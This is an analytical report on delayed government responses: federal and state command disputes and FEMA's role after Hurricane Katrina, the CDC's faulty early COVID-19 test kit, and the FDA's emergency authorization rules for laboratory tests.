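The White House proposed a "dual-hat" commander, one officer who would lead both the National Guard and the active-duty troops, answering to the governor for the Guard and to the President for the troops. The military had used this arrangement at the 2004 political conventions and a summit that year, but with a National Guard officer in charge. This time the commander would have been Honoré, an active-duty general, and his federal superiors would have prevailed in any disagreement with the state. Blanco's advisers thought this amounted to federalization. Lieutenant General Steven Blum, chief of the National Guard Bureau, had told her on Thursday that she did not need to give up command to get more federal help.

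It is unclear whether this dispute delayed the troops. About 62 hours passed between the Army's alert and Bush's announcement, although the 82nd Airborne, one of the two divisions, advertised that it could deploy within 18 hours. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate committee that the military needed to settle the command structure before sending a large force. Brown said officials had told Blanco that troops could come faster under a single command. But the White House and Blanco's office both denied that the negotiations had delayed the deployment. The White House refused to let the committee interview its staff, and the Pentagon told its officials not to discuss their conversations with the White House. The announcement came about two hours after Blanco's refusal, which suggests but does not prove that Bush had been waiting for her answer.

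Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense who had supported the dual-hat proposal, later said he was glad Bush had not used it. He argued that a president and a governor will almost inevitably disagree in a crisis, and that their shared commander would be caught between them.

More troops would have helped most at the Convention Center. State officials learned on Wednesday that people were gathering there, but Landreneau told the Guard officers evacuating the Superdome to stick to their mission. When Guard troops went in at noon on Friday, they secured the building in less than 15 minutes without incident. The active-duty troops whom Bush sent on Saturday mostly searched houses, cleared debris and helped with supplies. For people at the Superdome, the late buses seem to have mattered more than the argument over command.

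### Help that did not wait

The Coast Guard saved more than 33,000 people, according to *Overview*. The Coast Guard did not need a governor's request, because federal law gives it standing authority to carry out rescues. It also trains local commanders to act on their own judgment. One Coast Guard plane's crew was flying to check offshore oil rigs when it heard the rescue helicopters' radio traffic and diverted to New Orleans.

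States also helped one another quickly. Louisiana began asking for Guard troops and equipment through the interstate compact three days before landfall, and helicopters from Oklahoma arrived on the day of the storm. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the compact filled 2,188 requests and sent about 68,000 people to Louisiana and Mississippi, including 48,477 Guard troops. The states had settled questions of liability, reimbursement and professional licenses in advance, and each had named officials who could commit its resources.

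Some officials moved faster than even the compact allowed. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency management director, sent search and rescue teams to Mississippi on a verbal request. On September 1, he wrote that he was buying water and ice for the state's coastal counties without being sure he had a formal assignment. Bill Carwile, FEMA's coordinator in Mississippi, replied that Fugate was doing the right thing and promised to sort out the paperwork later. The two had worked together during Florida's 2004 hurricanes, and the trust they had built probably made his promise easier to give and accept.

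The compact was too slow for the largest troop movements. At 7:21 a.m. on Wednesday, Landreneau phoned Blum and asked for 5,000 more soldiers. Within minutes, Blum's staff were contacting Guard commanders around the country, and more than 30,000 troops deployed within about 96 hours. The House committee's praise for the compact needs some qualification, because the total it credits to the compact appears to include troops whom the Guard Bureau had mobilized by phone.

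The Pentagon also moved quickly once FEMA asked for help with supplies. FEMA did not ask until Thursday, September 1, and an official told its staff that Chertoff would have to call the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld approved the request orally on Friday, a day before the paperwork was complete, and military planners had already started work. They found that trucks meant to take food to Mississippi had gone to Louisiana, and arranged to fly in about 50,000 cases of meals that weekend. Senior DHS and Pentagon officials then jointly drafted seven more requests for the Pentagon to approve.

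Acting without coordination caused problems. Many Guard troops did not know what their mission would be, or where, until they reached Louisiana. Coast Guard crews flew survivors from Mississippi to Alabama hospitals that were already full, until Alabama sent staff to help direct the flights. These problems arose because help went to the wrong place, which was easier to correct than help not arriving at all.

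### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

FEMA had been an independent agency since 1979, and in the 1990s its director joined the President's cabinet. Congress moved FEMA into DHS in 2003 so that one department could prepare for both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. This put the Secretary of Homeland Security between FEMA's director and the President.

Critics say the reform weakened FEMA. The Senate committee found that DHS had moved some disaster preparation grants to other parts of the department, which damaged FEMA's relationships with state and local officials. The new structure also gave important decisions to Chertoff, who told the House committee that he was not a hurricane expert.

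He seemed unsure about one of the new positions himself. On Tuesday evening, he named Brown the "principal federal official" for Katrina and later described him as his battlefield commander. But the response plan gave that official no power to direct other agencies. When Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen replaced Brown, DHS took almost two weeks to recognize that Allen lacked the authority to commit federal money. The government then had to appoint him to a second position.

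FEMA had also responded poorly to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was an independent agency. The Coast Guard moved into DHS at the same time as FEMA and performed much better during Katrina. The reorganization probably harmed FEMA's preparations more than its response that week, since DHS's structure did not stop Brown from ordering buses on Monday. The Senate committee recommended replacing FEMA with a stronger agency that would remain in DHS.

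### Why did the help come so late?

One explanation is federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that FEMA's coordinator could not command a governor or even other federal agencies. The command dispute shows how shared authority can create confusion, but Mississippi was under the same federal laws, and its governor, Haley Barbour, said he never saw a need for federal troops. The House committee that investigated Katrina defended state authority but rejected a system in which federal agencies wait for requests that local officials may be unable to make. The federal government could already send help without being asked, so changing the law would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

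There is stronger evidence for poor leadership. The Senate committee concluded that the federal failure to prepare buses was at least partly a failure of leadership, not of law. It criticized Bush, Chertoff and Blanco for a lack of engagement and initiative. The response to Hurricane Rita also supports this view. When Rita threatened the Gulf Coast less than a month later, FEMA sent more than 300 people to prepare for an evacuation under the same laws and the same secretary. But officials had just watched Katrina, and it is easier to prepare for a kind of disaster that has recently happened.

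In a 2006 article in *Public Choice*, the economists Russell Sobel and Peter Leeson argued that too many layers of government had the power to hold up aid, and that officials in public agencies are too cautious because they expect more blame for a visible mistake than for failing to act. The FEMA official who thought 500 buses were too many fits this argument, as do the staff who waited for written requests. But the Coast Guard is a public agency too, and its crews acted immediately, which suggests that the number of approvals an official needs matters more than whether the official works for the government.

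The scale of the disaster also made delays more likely. Katrina devastated 90,000 square miles, an area about the size of the United Kingdom, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. FEMA moved more truckloads of supplies in the days after landfall than it had for all four major hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004, and still could not keep up. But scale does not explain why the order for buses took 36 hours to issue, because the first bus arrived within five hours of the order.

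The National Hurricane Center puts Katrina's death toll at 1,392, a figure published in 2023 that replaced an earlier estimate of 1,833. The toll does not show how many people died because help was late. Many of the dead had drowned in their homes, and buses sent to the Superdome would not have helped them.

### From the 2006 reforms to the Texas floods

Within days of the storm, Bush ordered a review of the response. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the review produced 125 recommendations and called for the military to prepare for a significant supporting role in future catastrophes.

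In September 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. FEMA stayed in DHS, but the act limited the secretary's power to reorganize the agency and returned most of the preparedness programs FEMA had lost. It also required FEMA's administrator to have emergency management experience and made the administrator the President's principal adviser on the subject. The House committee had found that Bush did not have regular access to a senior disaster professional.

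Congress also reconsidered who should command the troops. Another 2006 law made it easier for a president to use the military after a natural disaster, but governors objected and Congress repealed the change in 2008. A law signed in 2011 made it the usual arrangement for Guard and active-duty forces working together to serve under a dual-status commander, whom the governor must accept.

The 2006 act did not prevent a secretary from controlling FEMA's spending. In June 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem began requiring her personal approval for contracts and grants above $100,000. On July 4, flash floods in central Texas killed more than 100 people. CNN, citing unnamed FEMA officials, reported that Noem did not authorize FEMA's urban search and rescue teams to deploy until July 7, more than 72 hours after the flooding began.

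DHS rejected the criticism and said it had immediately sent other rescuers, including the Coast Guard. David Richardson, FEMA's acting head at the time, told a House committee that the response was a model for handling disasters. The delay to FEMA's teams may not have caused any deaths, since Texas had its own rescue teams working and officials reported finding no survivors after July 4.

The spending rule may have done more harm to survivors seeking aid. *The New York Times* reported that FEMA's contracts with call center companies expired on July 5 and that Noem did not renew them until July 10. FEMA answered nearly all calls to its disaster line on July 5, about 36 percent the next day and 16 percent the day after. Noem disputed this report too.

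FEMA's future is now more secure, but the agency is smaller. Richardson, who had tried to dismantle it, now says the administration has abandoned that goal, according to NPR's *He tried to eliminate FEMA* (2026). In August 2026, Cameron Hamilton became FEMA's first permanent administrator in more than a year. The agency's staff fell by 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300 (Frank, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, 2026). Congressional auditors warned that it was at risk of critically low staffing.

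Federal aid has also become slower and less certain. Americans now routinely wait weeks or months for the President to approve aid after major disasters, according to the Associated Press's *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid* (2026). Richardson's *Last Chance* describes a leaked FEMA memo that calls for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months, though Richardson doubts the plan will succeed. Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026) reports that in October 2026 FEMA's chief told state officials to build up their financial reserves and emergency capabilities so they could handle most disasters without federal help.

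## The CDC's faulty COVID-19 test kit

The CDC's scientists began designing a COVID-19 test in January 2020, before anyone had found a case in the United States. Unlike many federal officials during Katrina, they did not wait for a request. On February 6, the CDC's kits reached public health laboratories, 27 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Most laboratories could not get the kits to work, and the CDC took another 20 days to let them leave out the faulty part.

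### How the test works

The test checks a sample, usually a swab from the nose or throat, for the virus's genetic material. It uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first copies any RNA in the sample into DNA. Two primers, which are short manufactured pieces of DNA, then attach to the ends of the chosen stretch and mark where copying starts. Between them attaches a probe that carries a dye and a chemical that hides the dye's glow. Copying separates the dye from the chemical, so the tube glows more brightly as the copies build up.

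A machine heats and cools the tube in cycles, and each cycle can double the number of copies. Forty doublings would turn one molecule into about a trillion. Lu, Wang and colleagues reported in *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* (2020) that the CDC's test could reliably detect five copies of viral RNA in a tube. With a test this sensitive, a trace of matching DNA on someone's clothes can cause a false positive.

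The CDC's test looked for three stretches of one gene, each with its own primers and probe. Two of them, N1 and N2, were specific to the new virus, while the third, N3, occurs in the whole family of SARS-like viruses. The designers had only one published genome, and they included N3 partly in case the virus mutated. A patient's result was positive only if all three probes glowed within 40 cycles, and negative only if none did. Any other result was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test. If the result was still unclear, the laboratory had to contact the CDC about sending the sample to Atlanta.

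Before testing patients, each laboratory had to check the kit against two controls. The positive control, which contained manufactured copies of the viral sequences, had to glow, and the negative control, usually purified water, had to stay dark. If the water glowed, either matching DNA had contaminated the reagents (the primers and probes) or the reagents were reacting with one another.

### From the genome to a usable kit

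Three CDC laboratories made the kit. The Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory designed it and checked its quality, the Core Lab manufactured the reagents, and a third laboratory packed the boxes. Most of the dates below come from *Summary of the Findings* (2020), an investigation by the Office of the General Counsel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and from BuzzFeed News, which obtained the office's interview notes.

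| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 10 | Chinese scientists publish the genome; the respiratory virus laboratory orders reagents |
| January 14–15 | The Core Lab also makes synthetic pieces of the virus's genes |
| January 20 | The CDC's own laboratory confirms the first US case |
| January 23–28 | The Core Lab makes the reagents for the kits and hands them over for checking |
| February 1–2 | The third laboratory assembles the kits, which leave for a distribution center before final quality control |
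| February 4 | The FDA grants an emergency use authorization |
| February 6 | The first kits reach public health laboratories |
| February 8 | Laboratories report that their negative controls are glowing |
| February 16–17 | The CDC deep-cleans two Core Lab rooms |
| February 26 | The CDC lets laboratories leave out N3 |
| February 28 | The CDC has distributed an improved kit |

N3 failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that first tried it, and a few laboratories also had trouble with N1. A week later, only nine state or city laboratories could use the kit.

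The CDC had already been using the same design successfully. Its scientists in Atlanta tested patients' samples with a laboratory-developed test, meaning one that a single laboratory designs, validates and uses itself. In that work, Lu and colleagues ran 185 negative controls, and none produced a signal. The failure therefore arose somewhere in the process of turning a test that worked for its designers into a product that other people could use.

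### A research laboratory becomes a factory

*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, is the fullest account of how the CDC managed the work. The CDC assigns a new disease to whichever laboratory studies its closest relatives. The respiratory virus laboratory covered SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, so it got the job. It had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. It did research and had no written procedures for making a test kit.

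The CDC's influenza laboratory did have such procedures, because it produced a flu test every year. Stephen Lindstrom, who led the respiratory virus laboratory, had worked there and helped create the successful test for the 2009 flu pandemic. On January 15, he told managers that he needed about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza division. He got about 13, some of them part-time. Colleagues remembered him pleading with other parts of the agency, some of which were trying to keep their own teams together. He managed every stage of the work and did much of it himself, and when the kits failed, he had to find out why.

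A shortage of space led to another risky decision. The scientists needed pieces of the virus's genes to check that the reagents could detect it, but the CDC had no samples. Outside manufacturers said they could not help for at least two weeks, according to the inspector general. The respiratory virus laboratory therefore asked the Core Lab to make the gene pieces as well as the reagents. The Core Lab normally kept these jobs apart, because a stray gene piece in the reagents would make every test look positive. It refused at first, then agreed and used separate rooms and machines. BuzzFeed News reported that the CDC had taken the same risk with its MERS test, which was also contaminated at first.

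Senior managers constantly asked when the test would be ready but provided little supervision. HHS OIG found no record that they had discussed or approved the scientific strategy. Managers at the center that oversaw the laboratory said they had trusted its scientists because most of the managers were not scientists. On January 21, the CDC moved to an agency-wide response and set up a laboratory task force, but it only passed progress reports between the scientists and the agency's leaders. Timothy Stenzel, an FDA official who visited in late February, said that no single person could explain the whole process to him.

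These weaknesses were organizational. The CDC employed people who knew how to manufacture a kit, and a rule assigning them production for any virus could have put them in charge from the beginning. They might not have designed N3 any better, but they would have been more likely to have one agreed procedure for checking it.

### The check that came too late

The respiratory virus laboratory used two incompatible computer systems to track its documents, and staff could not tell drafts and obsolete instructions from current ones. As a result, the CDC had about four versions of the quality control procedure, according to the inspector general. It used one to check a small trial batch, another in its application to the FDA, a third to get approval for its own patient testing and a fourth in the instructions it sent to public health laboratories.

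NPR's *CDC Report* describes an internal review that the agency never released. The first round of quality control on the finished kits followed the wrong procedure. When staff used the right one on February 6, the result suggested that the kit could fail 33 percent of the time, but the CDC did not recall the kits or warn the laboratories. The agency had set no pass mark, so the decision fell to Lindstrom. Three officials told NPR that he chose not to recall the kits. He may have thought the check was wrong, or that a 33 percent failure rate was acceptable. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had worked with him, called him meticulous and was surprised by the finding.

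It is less clear that anyone knew of this result before the kits went out. Officials told NPR that there was still time to stop them. But the HHS lawyers found that the kits had left for the distribution center days earlier and that the CDC had sent them to 33 states by February 6. The inspector general, citing the same internal review, says staff noticed a discrepancy only after shipping. The lawyers' dates seem more plausible, since NPR also reports that kits arrived at laboratories on February 6. If they are right, an immediate warning would have saved about two days, because the laboratories found the problem themselves by February 8.

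Checking the kits properly before shipping them would have saved more time. The right procedure on February 1 could have revealed the fault a week before the laboratories found it. Even if the check had taken until February 6, waiting for it would have delayed the shipment by only four or five days.

### Contamination and a design flaw

For more than a year, the main explanation for the test's failure was contamination. In June 2020, the HHS lawyers concluded that one reagent had probably picked up positive control material in the respiratory virus laboratory. Stenzel had said that people entered and left without changing their coats, and that ingredients were assembled in a room where researchers had handled positive samples. CDC officials disputed his description. One told NPR that Stenzel had called the laboratory dirty because of some washed, empty beakers on a counter.

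CDC scientists later compared reagents from the failed kits with an earlier trial batch and, for N3, also with a commercial supplier's version (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*). They ran each set on plain water and then read the genetic sequence of whatever the machine had copied.

| Reagents | Water samples where N1 glowed | Water samples where N3 glowed |
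|---|---|---|
| CDC's trial batch | 0% | 0.5–2% |
| Failed kits | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial supplier | Not tested | 0.5–2% |

N1 and N3 had failed for different reasons. In the N1 samples, the researchers found DNA with four small differences from the real virus. These differences matched a synthetic gene piece that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits, so N1 was contaminated. The researchers found no such DNA in the N3 samples, but the end of the N3 probe could stick to the end of one of the N3 primers. The enzyme then copied the joined pieces and released the dye even with no virus present. Software that predicts such pairings flags this one, so an independent reviewer might have caught the problem from the design alone.

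However, the design flaw does not fully explain the failure. All three sets of N3 reagents had the same design, but only the kits failed almost every time. Lee and colleagues did not know why, but they suspected that storing the primers and probe together in one tube, then freezing and thawing them, might have contributed. The fault grew worse as reagents aged, and freshly made ones rarely glowed, which could explain why the early checks had looked good. BuzzFeed News also noted that companies went on using N3 successfully in their own tests.

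The source of the N1 contamination is also disputed. Three days after the lawyers' summary came out, a CDC laboratory official emailed the agency's leaders that the DNA's signature pointed to the Core Lab, which had made the gene pieces in January. Lee and colleagues think the contamination probably happened later, while the reagents were in another laboratory for quality checks. These accounts can be reconciled, because the signature identifies the material but not where it got into the reagents. The Core Lab had delivered that material to the respiratory virus laboratory on January 14, so the contamination could have happened in either place. Later tests found no contamination in the bulk reagents that the Core Lab had kept, which makes it more likely that the contamination happened in the respiratory virus laboratory.

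### Eighteen days to remove one component

N2 had never given a false signal, and most laboratories had reported trouble only with N3, so the CDC eventually told laboratories to ignore N3 and use the rest of the kit. Lu and colleagues checked this change against 2,437 samples from people with suspected infections. N1 and N2 alone gave the same result as all three in every case but one, and that sample had been inconclusive.

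The CDC took 18 days from the first complaints to make this change. It spent much of that time looking for contamination, and cleaned the Core Lab rooms before it knew what had gone wrong with N3. Many laboratories could plausibly have started testing 16 days sooner if the CDC had let them drop N3 on February 10, when the three CDC laboratories held an emergency meeting.

There were good reasons to hesitate. Contamination in one reagent might have spread to the others, and N1 was also failing in a few places, including New York. The FDA had authorized a test with three targets, so it had to accept a different test. The full comparison of 2,437 samples did not exist yet, although the CDC had been testing patients since January 18 and could have started with the results it had.

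The public health laboratories noticed the fault within two days and reported it at once. Of the four delays, deciding what to do accounted for nearly all the remaining time. The staff shortage probably made this delay worse, because Lindstrom was still responsible for both investigating the fault and making new components.

### One supplier for the whole country

The faulty kit would have mattered much less if laboratories had had another test to use. According to HHS OIG, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients until other laboratories could verify the kit. Other laboratories had developed tests but could not use them under the FDA's emergency rules. Almost every state therefore had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta because of a single production fault.

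The CDC could not test many people there. Lu and colleagues report that it tested 998 people with suspected infections between January 18 and February 27, or about 24 a day. Hong Kong was running 700 to 800 tests a day by early February, according to BuzzFeed News. The faulty kit was only part of the reason for the low number, because the CDC had also restricted testing mainly to people with symptoms who had traveled from China. But the shortage of tests made it harder to relax those limits. On February 29, Washington state reported what was then the country's first suspected COVID-19 death, the death of a man who had not qualified for a test.

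The CDC never meant its kit to serve every hospital. Commercial manufacturers normally take over when an outbreak requires large-scale testing. In early 2020 the companies were slow to start. Some had lost money on unsold tests for Ebola and Zika, and an industry group later said companies had waited for "clear signals that a testing market would materialize", as Medical Xpress (2023) reported.

At least one CDC scientist had warned about relying on a single source for tests. During the 2016 Zika outbreak, the virologist Robert Lanciotti alleged that the agency was promoting a less reliable test than one already in use. POGO's *CDC Whistleblower Identified the Fatal Flaw in Testing Years Ago* reports that he also criticized the agency's "rigid" approach, which left public health laboratories dependent on the CDC.

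Geoffrey Baird, a laboratory medicine specialist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that the CDC should not manufacture test kits and that a large company should be on standby to do it. Anne Schuchat, a former deputy director of the CDC, argued for keeping the agency involved because it develops tests in response to new pathogens, without worrying about whether they will make money. Both arguments have merit, but they concern different jobs, developing a test and mass-producing it. The CDC designed a test and had it running in Atlanta within about ten days of the genome's publication, when no company had a reason to. It then struggled with mass production, which companies do routinely. In 2021, congressional auditors recommended planning for such surges in demand, and CLN's *Federal Insider* (2021) describes contracts with kit manufacturers as a way to prepare.

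### Why the CDC did not use the WHO's test

On January 16, the World Health Organization (WHO) published instructions for a test that German scientists had developed, and dozens of countries adopted it. The CDC was already working on its own test. According to the inspector general's report, the agency stayed with that test because it had created it at the same time as the German one and because American rules required any test to be approved.

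According to the lawyers' interview notes, Xiaoyan Lu, the test's main designer, said the CDC also developed its own test because its scientists thought they could make a better one, as they believed they had done for MERS. The notes record the investigators' impressions, not her exact words. An unnamed CDC employee told BuzzFeed News that it was useful for the world to have two different tests, and that adopting a German one would have been politically impossible under President Trump.

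*Performance Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 PCR Assays Developed by WHO Referral Laboratories* (2020) compared several tests and found that one part of the German test gave positive results for every sample, including the negative controls. The CDC's N2 component did the same, although it had worked well elsewhere. The suspected cause in both cases was contamination, so an American laboratory could have contaminated the German test too.

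It was reasonable for the CDC to choose its own design in mid-January, because its test was ready within days and switching to another would still have required manufacturing kits. The lack of a backup is harder to defend. BuzzFeed News found that the CDC never validated any of the existing tests for use if its own failed. Doing so would have taken staff the laboratory did not have, but once the kits failed on February 8, a second test could have been worth far more than the effort it took.

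### Was the CDC slow?

In its defense, the CDC told the inspector general that it had decades of experience with diseases such as Ebola and Zika but much less with coronaviruses, and that advances in technology still let it produce COVID-19 kits faster than it had produced past kits. The inspector general gives the CDC some credit for supplying kits to 110 public health laboratories within four weeks of the genome's publication, and a working version within two months. It also credits the CDC with publishing enough information for others to make the test.

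This defense is fair to the scientists, some of whom worked around the clock, but it covers only the time until the kits shipped. Most laboratories waited 47 days after the genome was published for a usable test, and they had the faulty kits for the last 20 of those days. Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC during the 2009 flu pandemic, said he was "kind of stunned" by the failure. During that pandemic, the CDC had quickly produced a test that worked, with a larger laboratory and an established production system, which shows that speed did not have to come at the expense of quality.

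### What has changed since

The CDC changed its methods within months. According to Lee and colleagues, experts from outside the design team reviewed the plan for its next test, which detected both flu and COVID-19, and three public health laboratories tried the test before the CDC finalized it. In March 2022, the agency set up a board to review new tests before they leave the CDC. At least three of its scientists who did not help develop a test must examine it, and they can work faster in an emergency.

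The inspector general made six recommendations in 2023. HHS OIG now lists all of them as implemented:

| Recommendation | Closed |
|---|---|
| Write procedures for developing test kits | May 2024 |
| Correct the gaps in the CDC's emergency response framework | May 2024 |
| Plan how to find staff and laboratory space in an emergency | May 2024 |
| Give someone effective oversight of laboratory work during a response | May 2024 |
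| Use one document control system across the CDC | January 2025 |
| Run and evaluate a quality management system in every infectious disease laboratory | January 2025 |

These reforms address most of what went wrong inside the CDC, but the agency needs staff to carry them out. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported in October that the CDC was slow to rehire after cutting 30 percent of its workforce. Its rabies and poxvirus laboratories lost about half their staff, according to HealthDay's *Some CDC Lab Testing Paused Amid Internal Review* (2026). A plan to borrow scientists from other laboratories is less useful if those laboratories are also understaffed.

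By April 2026, the CDC had paused its testing for 31 diseases, including rabies (QOSHE, *CDC pauses dozens of infectious disease tests*, 2026), during a review of test quality that began in 2024. HealthDay reported that Scott Becker, the head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, thought staff cuts might be involved, but CIDRAP News' *State public health labs step up as CDC pauses testing* said he considered the pause unrelated to them. The CDC failed to pause a doubtful test in February 2020, so the review may be a sign that the reforms are working. Some state laboratories could also take over certain tests, which few could do for COVID-19.

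The department has made less progress on the country's dependence on a single test. In GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), congressional auditors recommended a national testing strategy, with clear roles for public and private laboratories, and a permanent forum where they could coordinate. All four recommendations were still open in August 2026. Officials had signed an agreement on emergency testing capacity with seven associations, but the auditors found that it left out hospitals, universities and some federal agencies. The department expected to give the auditors a national testing framework in December 2026, almost seven years after the kits failed.

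## The authorization rules that kept other laboratories from testing for COVID-19

While the CDC's test kit was failing in February 2020, many hospital and university laboratories had the staff and equipment to make their own tests. Normally, they could have used these tests on patients without asking the FDA. But after the health secretary declared on February 4 that the emergency justified faster access to tests, the FDA required an emergency use authorization (EUA) for each test. Until February 29, only the CDC had an EUA.

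### How an emergency power became an obstacle

Two federal laws apply to laboratory testing. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes the FDA responsible for medical devices, including the test kits that companies sell. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover the laboratories. Under CLIA, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the same department as the FDA, certifies each laboratory for tests of a certain complexity. The laboratory must employ qualified staff and show that any new test it develops is accurate before reporting results from it. Inspectors visit every two years.

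Laboratory-developed tests fall between the two laws. The FDA has long maintained that they are devices, but for decades it chose not to enforce its requirements for most of these tests, which were fairly simple and not widely available. This practice is called enforcement discretion.

The emergency changed the position of these laboratories in three steps:

1. On February 4, the health secretary determined that the virus could significantly affect national security or the health of Americans abroad, and declared that circumstances justified EUAs for tests.
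2. The FDA could then authorize a test if the disease was serious, the test might be effective, its benefits outweighed its risks and no adequate approved alternative existed.
3. The FDA decided that laboratories needed this authorization for their own tests too.

The first two steps helped companies that sold test kits, which already needed the FDA's permission. They now had to show only that a test "may be effective", and according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), their applications would be 100 or 200 pages long instead of about 2,000. Hospital laboratories had not needed the FDA's permission before, so even the shorter application was a new obstacle for them.

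FDA officials told GAO that they required EUAs because inaccurate tests can undermine the response to an emergency. They said they had expected the same of laboratories in six earlier emergencies, including the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Gibbs and Javitt dispute this in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, saying that the FDA used enforcement discretion for laboratories' own H1N1 tests. Both accounts could be true if the agency expected laboratories to apply in 2009 but did not stop those that never did.

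### Did the FDA have to require authorization?

The legal scholars Evans and Clayton (2020) argue in *Deadly Delay* that the FDA had no clear authority to require an emergency use authorization (EUA) for a laboratory's own test. The EUA law covers drugs, devices and biological products, and they consider such a test part of a professional service. They concede that its chemicals and machines seem to fit the legal definition of a device. But they compare the test to a pair of reading glasses that a doctor makes to wear while writing prescriptions. The glasses help the doctor treat disease, yet they are not a device for the FDA to regulate. They think the FDA was right to require an EUA for the CDC's kit because the CDC shipped it to other laboratories.

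Evans and Clayton also argue that CLIA already provided much of the protection that the FDA wanted. They acknowledge that inspectors may not see the data behind a new test until months after a laboratory starts using it, and that congressional auditors found in 2006 that enforcement was lax. CLIA also does not check whether a result means anything for a patient's health. This is a serious gap for genetic tests, since scientists may not know what a particular variant does, but it matters much less for a test that looks for a virus.

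Gibbs and Javitt argue more simply that even if the FDA had the authority, no law forced the agency to use it, and it could have kept exercising enforcement discretion. They are lawyers who represent laboratories and test makers, so they have an interest in looser rules. But the FDA's own actions support their argument. On February 29, it let many laboratories start testing before they had an EUA, and it didn't need a new law to do so. The requirement was an organizational cause of delay, because laboratories that were ready could have started sooner under a different FDA policy.

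It is harder to say how many laboratories were ready. The FDA told GAO that until the end of February no developer except the CDC had sent it data from testing patients' samples. Developers needed these samples to show that their tests worked, but few existed in the United States. Among developers who later told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had tried to get samples or other validation material, 77 percent found it at least somewhat challenging (*FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies*, 2022).

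The FDA's rules worsened an existing shortage of patient samples. The agency learned in mid-February that developers were struggling, and on February 29 it recommended using fewer patient samples and more "contrived" ones, made by adding viral material to human specimens. Gibbs and Javitt point out that uncertainty about the rules also discouraged some laboratories from developing a test. Others did not know they were allowed to apply. The absence of applications therefore does not show that the authorization requirement was harmless.

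### Seven working laboratories

The FDA authorized the CDC's kit one day after receiving the complete application. It expected the kit to meet the country's needs until other developers were ready. On February 10, the CDC told the FDA that 10 public health laboratories were having trouble with the kit, and two days later the number had risen to 26. But the CDC had made the kit available to 115 laboratories, so the FDA could still believe that dozens were testing patients.

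The FDA learned otherwise from the news media. On February 21, it asked the CDC for clarification, and the CDC replied that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, this "surprised FDA". The CDC assured the FDA that these seven laboratories and its own in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs.

Nobody had told the FDA because, once it authorizes a test, it normally deals with the developer, not with the laboratories that use the test. The laboratories reported their problems to the CDC, which had developed the test and was also trying to repair the kit. The FDA joined the regular calls between the CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories only after the association wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, on February 24 to ask that some of its members be allowed to use their own tests immediately.

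Hahn replied on February 26. Gibbs and Javitt report that the FDA turned down the request and insisted that every laboratory's test go through the EUA process. Three days later, the FDA changed its policy.

| Date in 2020 | What the FDA allowed |
|---|---|
| February 4 | The CDC's kit, under the first EUA |
| February 29 | Laboratories certified for high-complexity work may use their own tests if they validate them, notify the FDA and apply for an EUA within 15 business days; New York State's health department receives the second EUA |
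| March 12–13 | Tests from the manufacturers Roche and Thermo Fisher, under EUAs |
| March 16 | Manufacturers may distribute diagnostic tests before receiving an EUA; states may authorize their own laboratories; antibody tests need no EUA; LabCorp receives the first EUA for a commercial laboratory's own test |
| May 4 | Companies selling antibody tests must apply for an EUA |

Within a week of the February 29 policy, seven laboratories had notified the FDA that they would start testing. That number rose to 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. Production of the CDC's test also grew quickly once outside companies took it over. They released more than a million tests in the first week of March and more than 10 million in the third, though some of these may not have been used.

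The March 16 policy for manufacturers attracted much less interest, and most manufacturers still applied for an EUA first. An EUA protected them from some lawsuits, and one company that went ahead without one told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for its test. Manufacturers therefore still had legal and financial reasons to seek authorization after the FDA relaxed its rule.

### A task force with the wrong job

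In 2019, the FDA, the CDC and CMS had set up the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics to try to prevent this kind of problem. They had learned from their experience with the Zika virus that authorizing a test did not ensure that laboratories could use it. The task force, chaired by the CDC, was to meet twice a year to prepare for emergencies, and again as soon as one began.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics*, the task force first met about COVID-19 on January 15, 2020, five days before the first confirmed American case, and then generally met every week. At the second meeting, the FDA briefed the others on the CDC's work toward an emergency use authorization. The CDC and CMS had closer contact with laboratories than the FDA did, and they often passed on what they heard.

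Yet five weeks after the first meeting, the FDA still did not know how few public health laboratories were testing. The inspector general does not explain why this never came up, but the task force's narrow scope is a likely reason. Its job was to help laboratories use authorized tests correctly, and it did not cover developing, manufacturing or distributing them. The CDC's failure was in manufacturing, and no single federal body oversaw the whole process. The task force had also planned to write down each agency's role in helping laboratories start using a test, but had not finished when the pandemic began.

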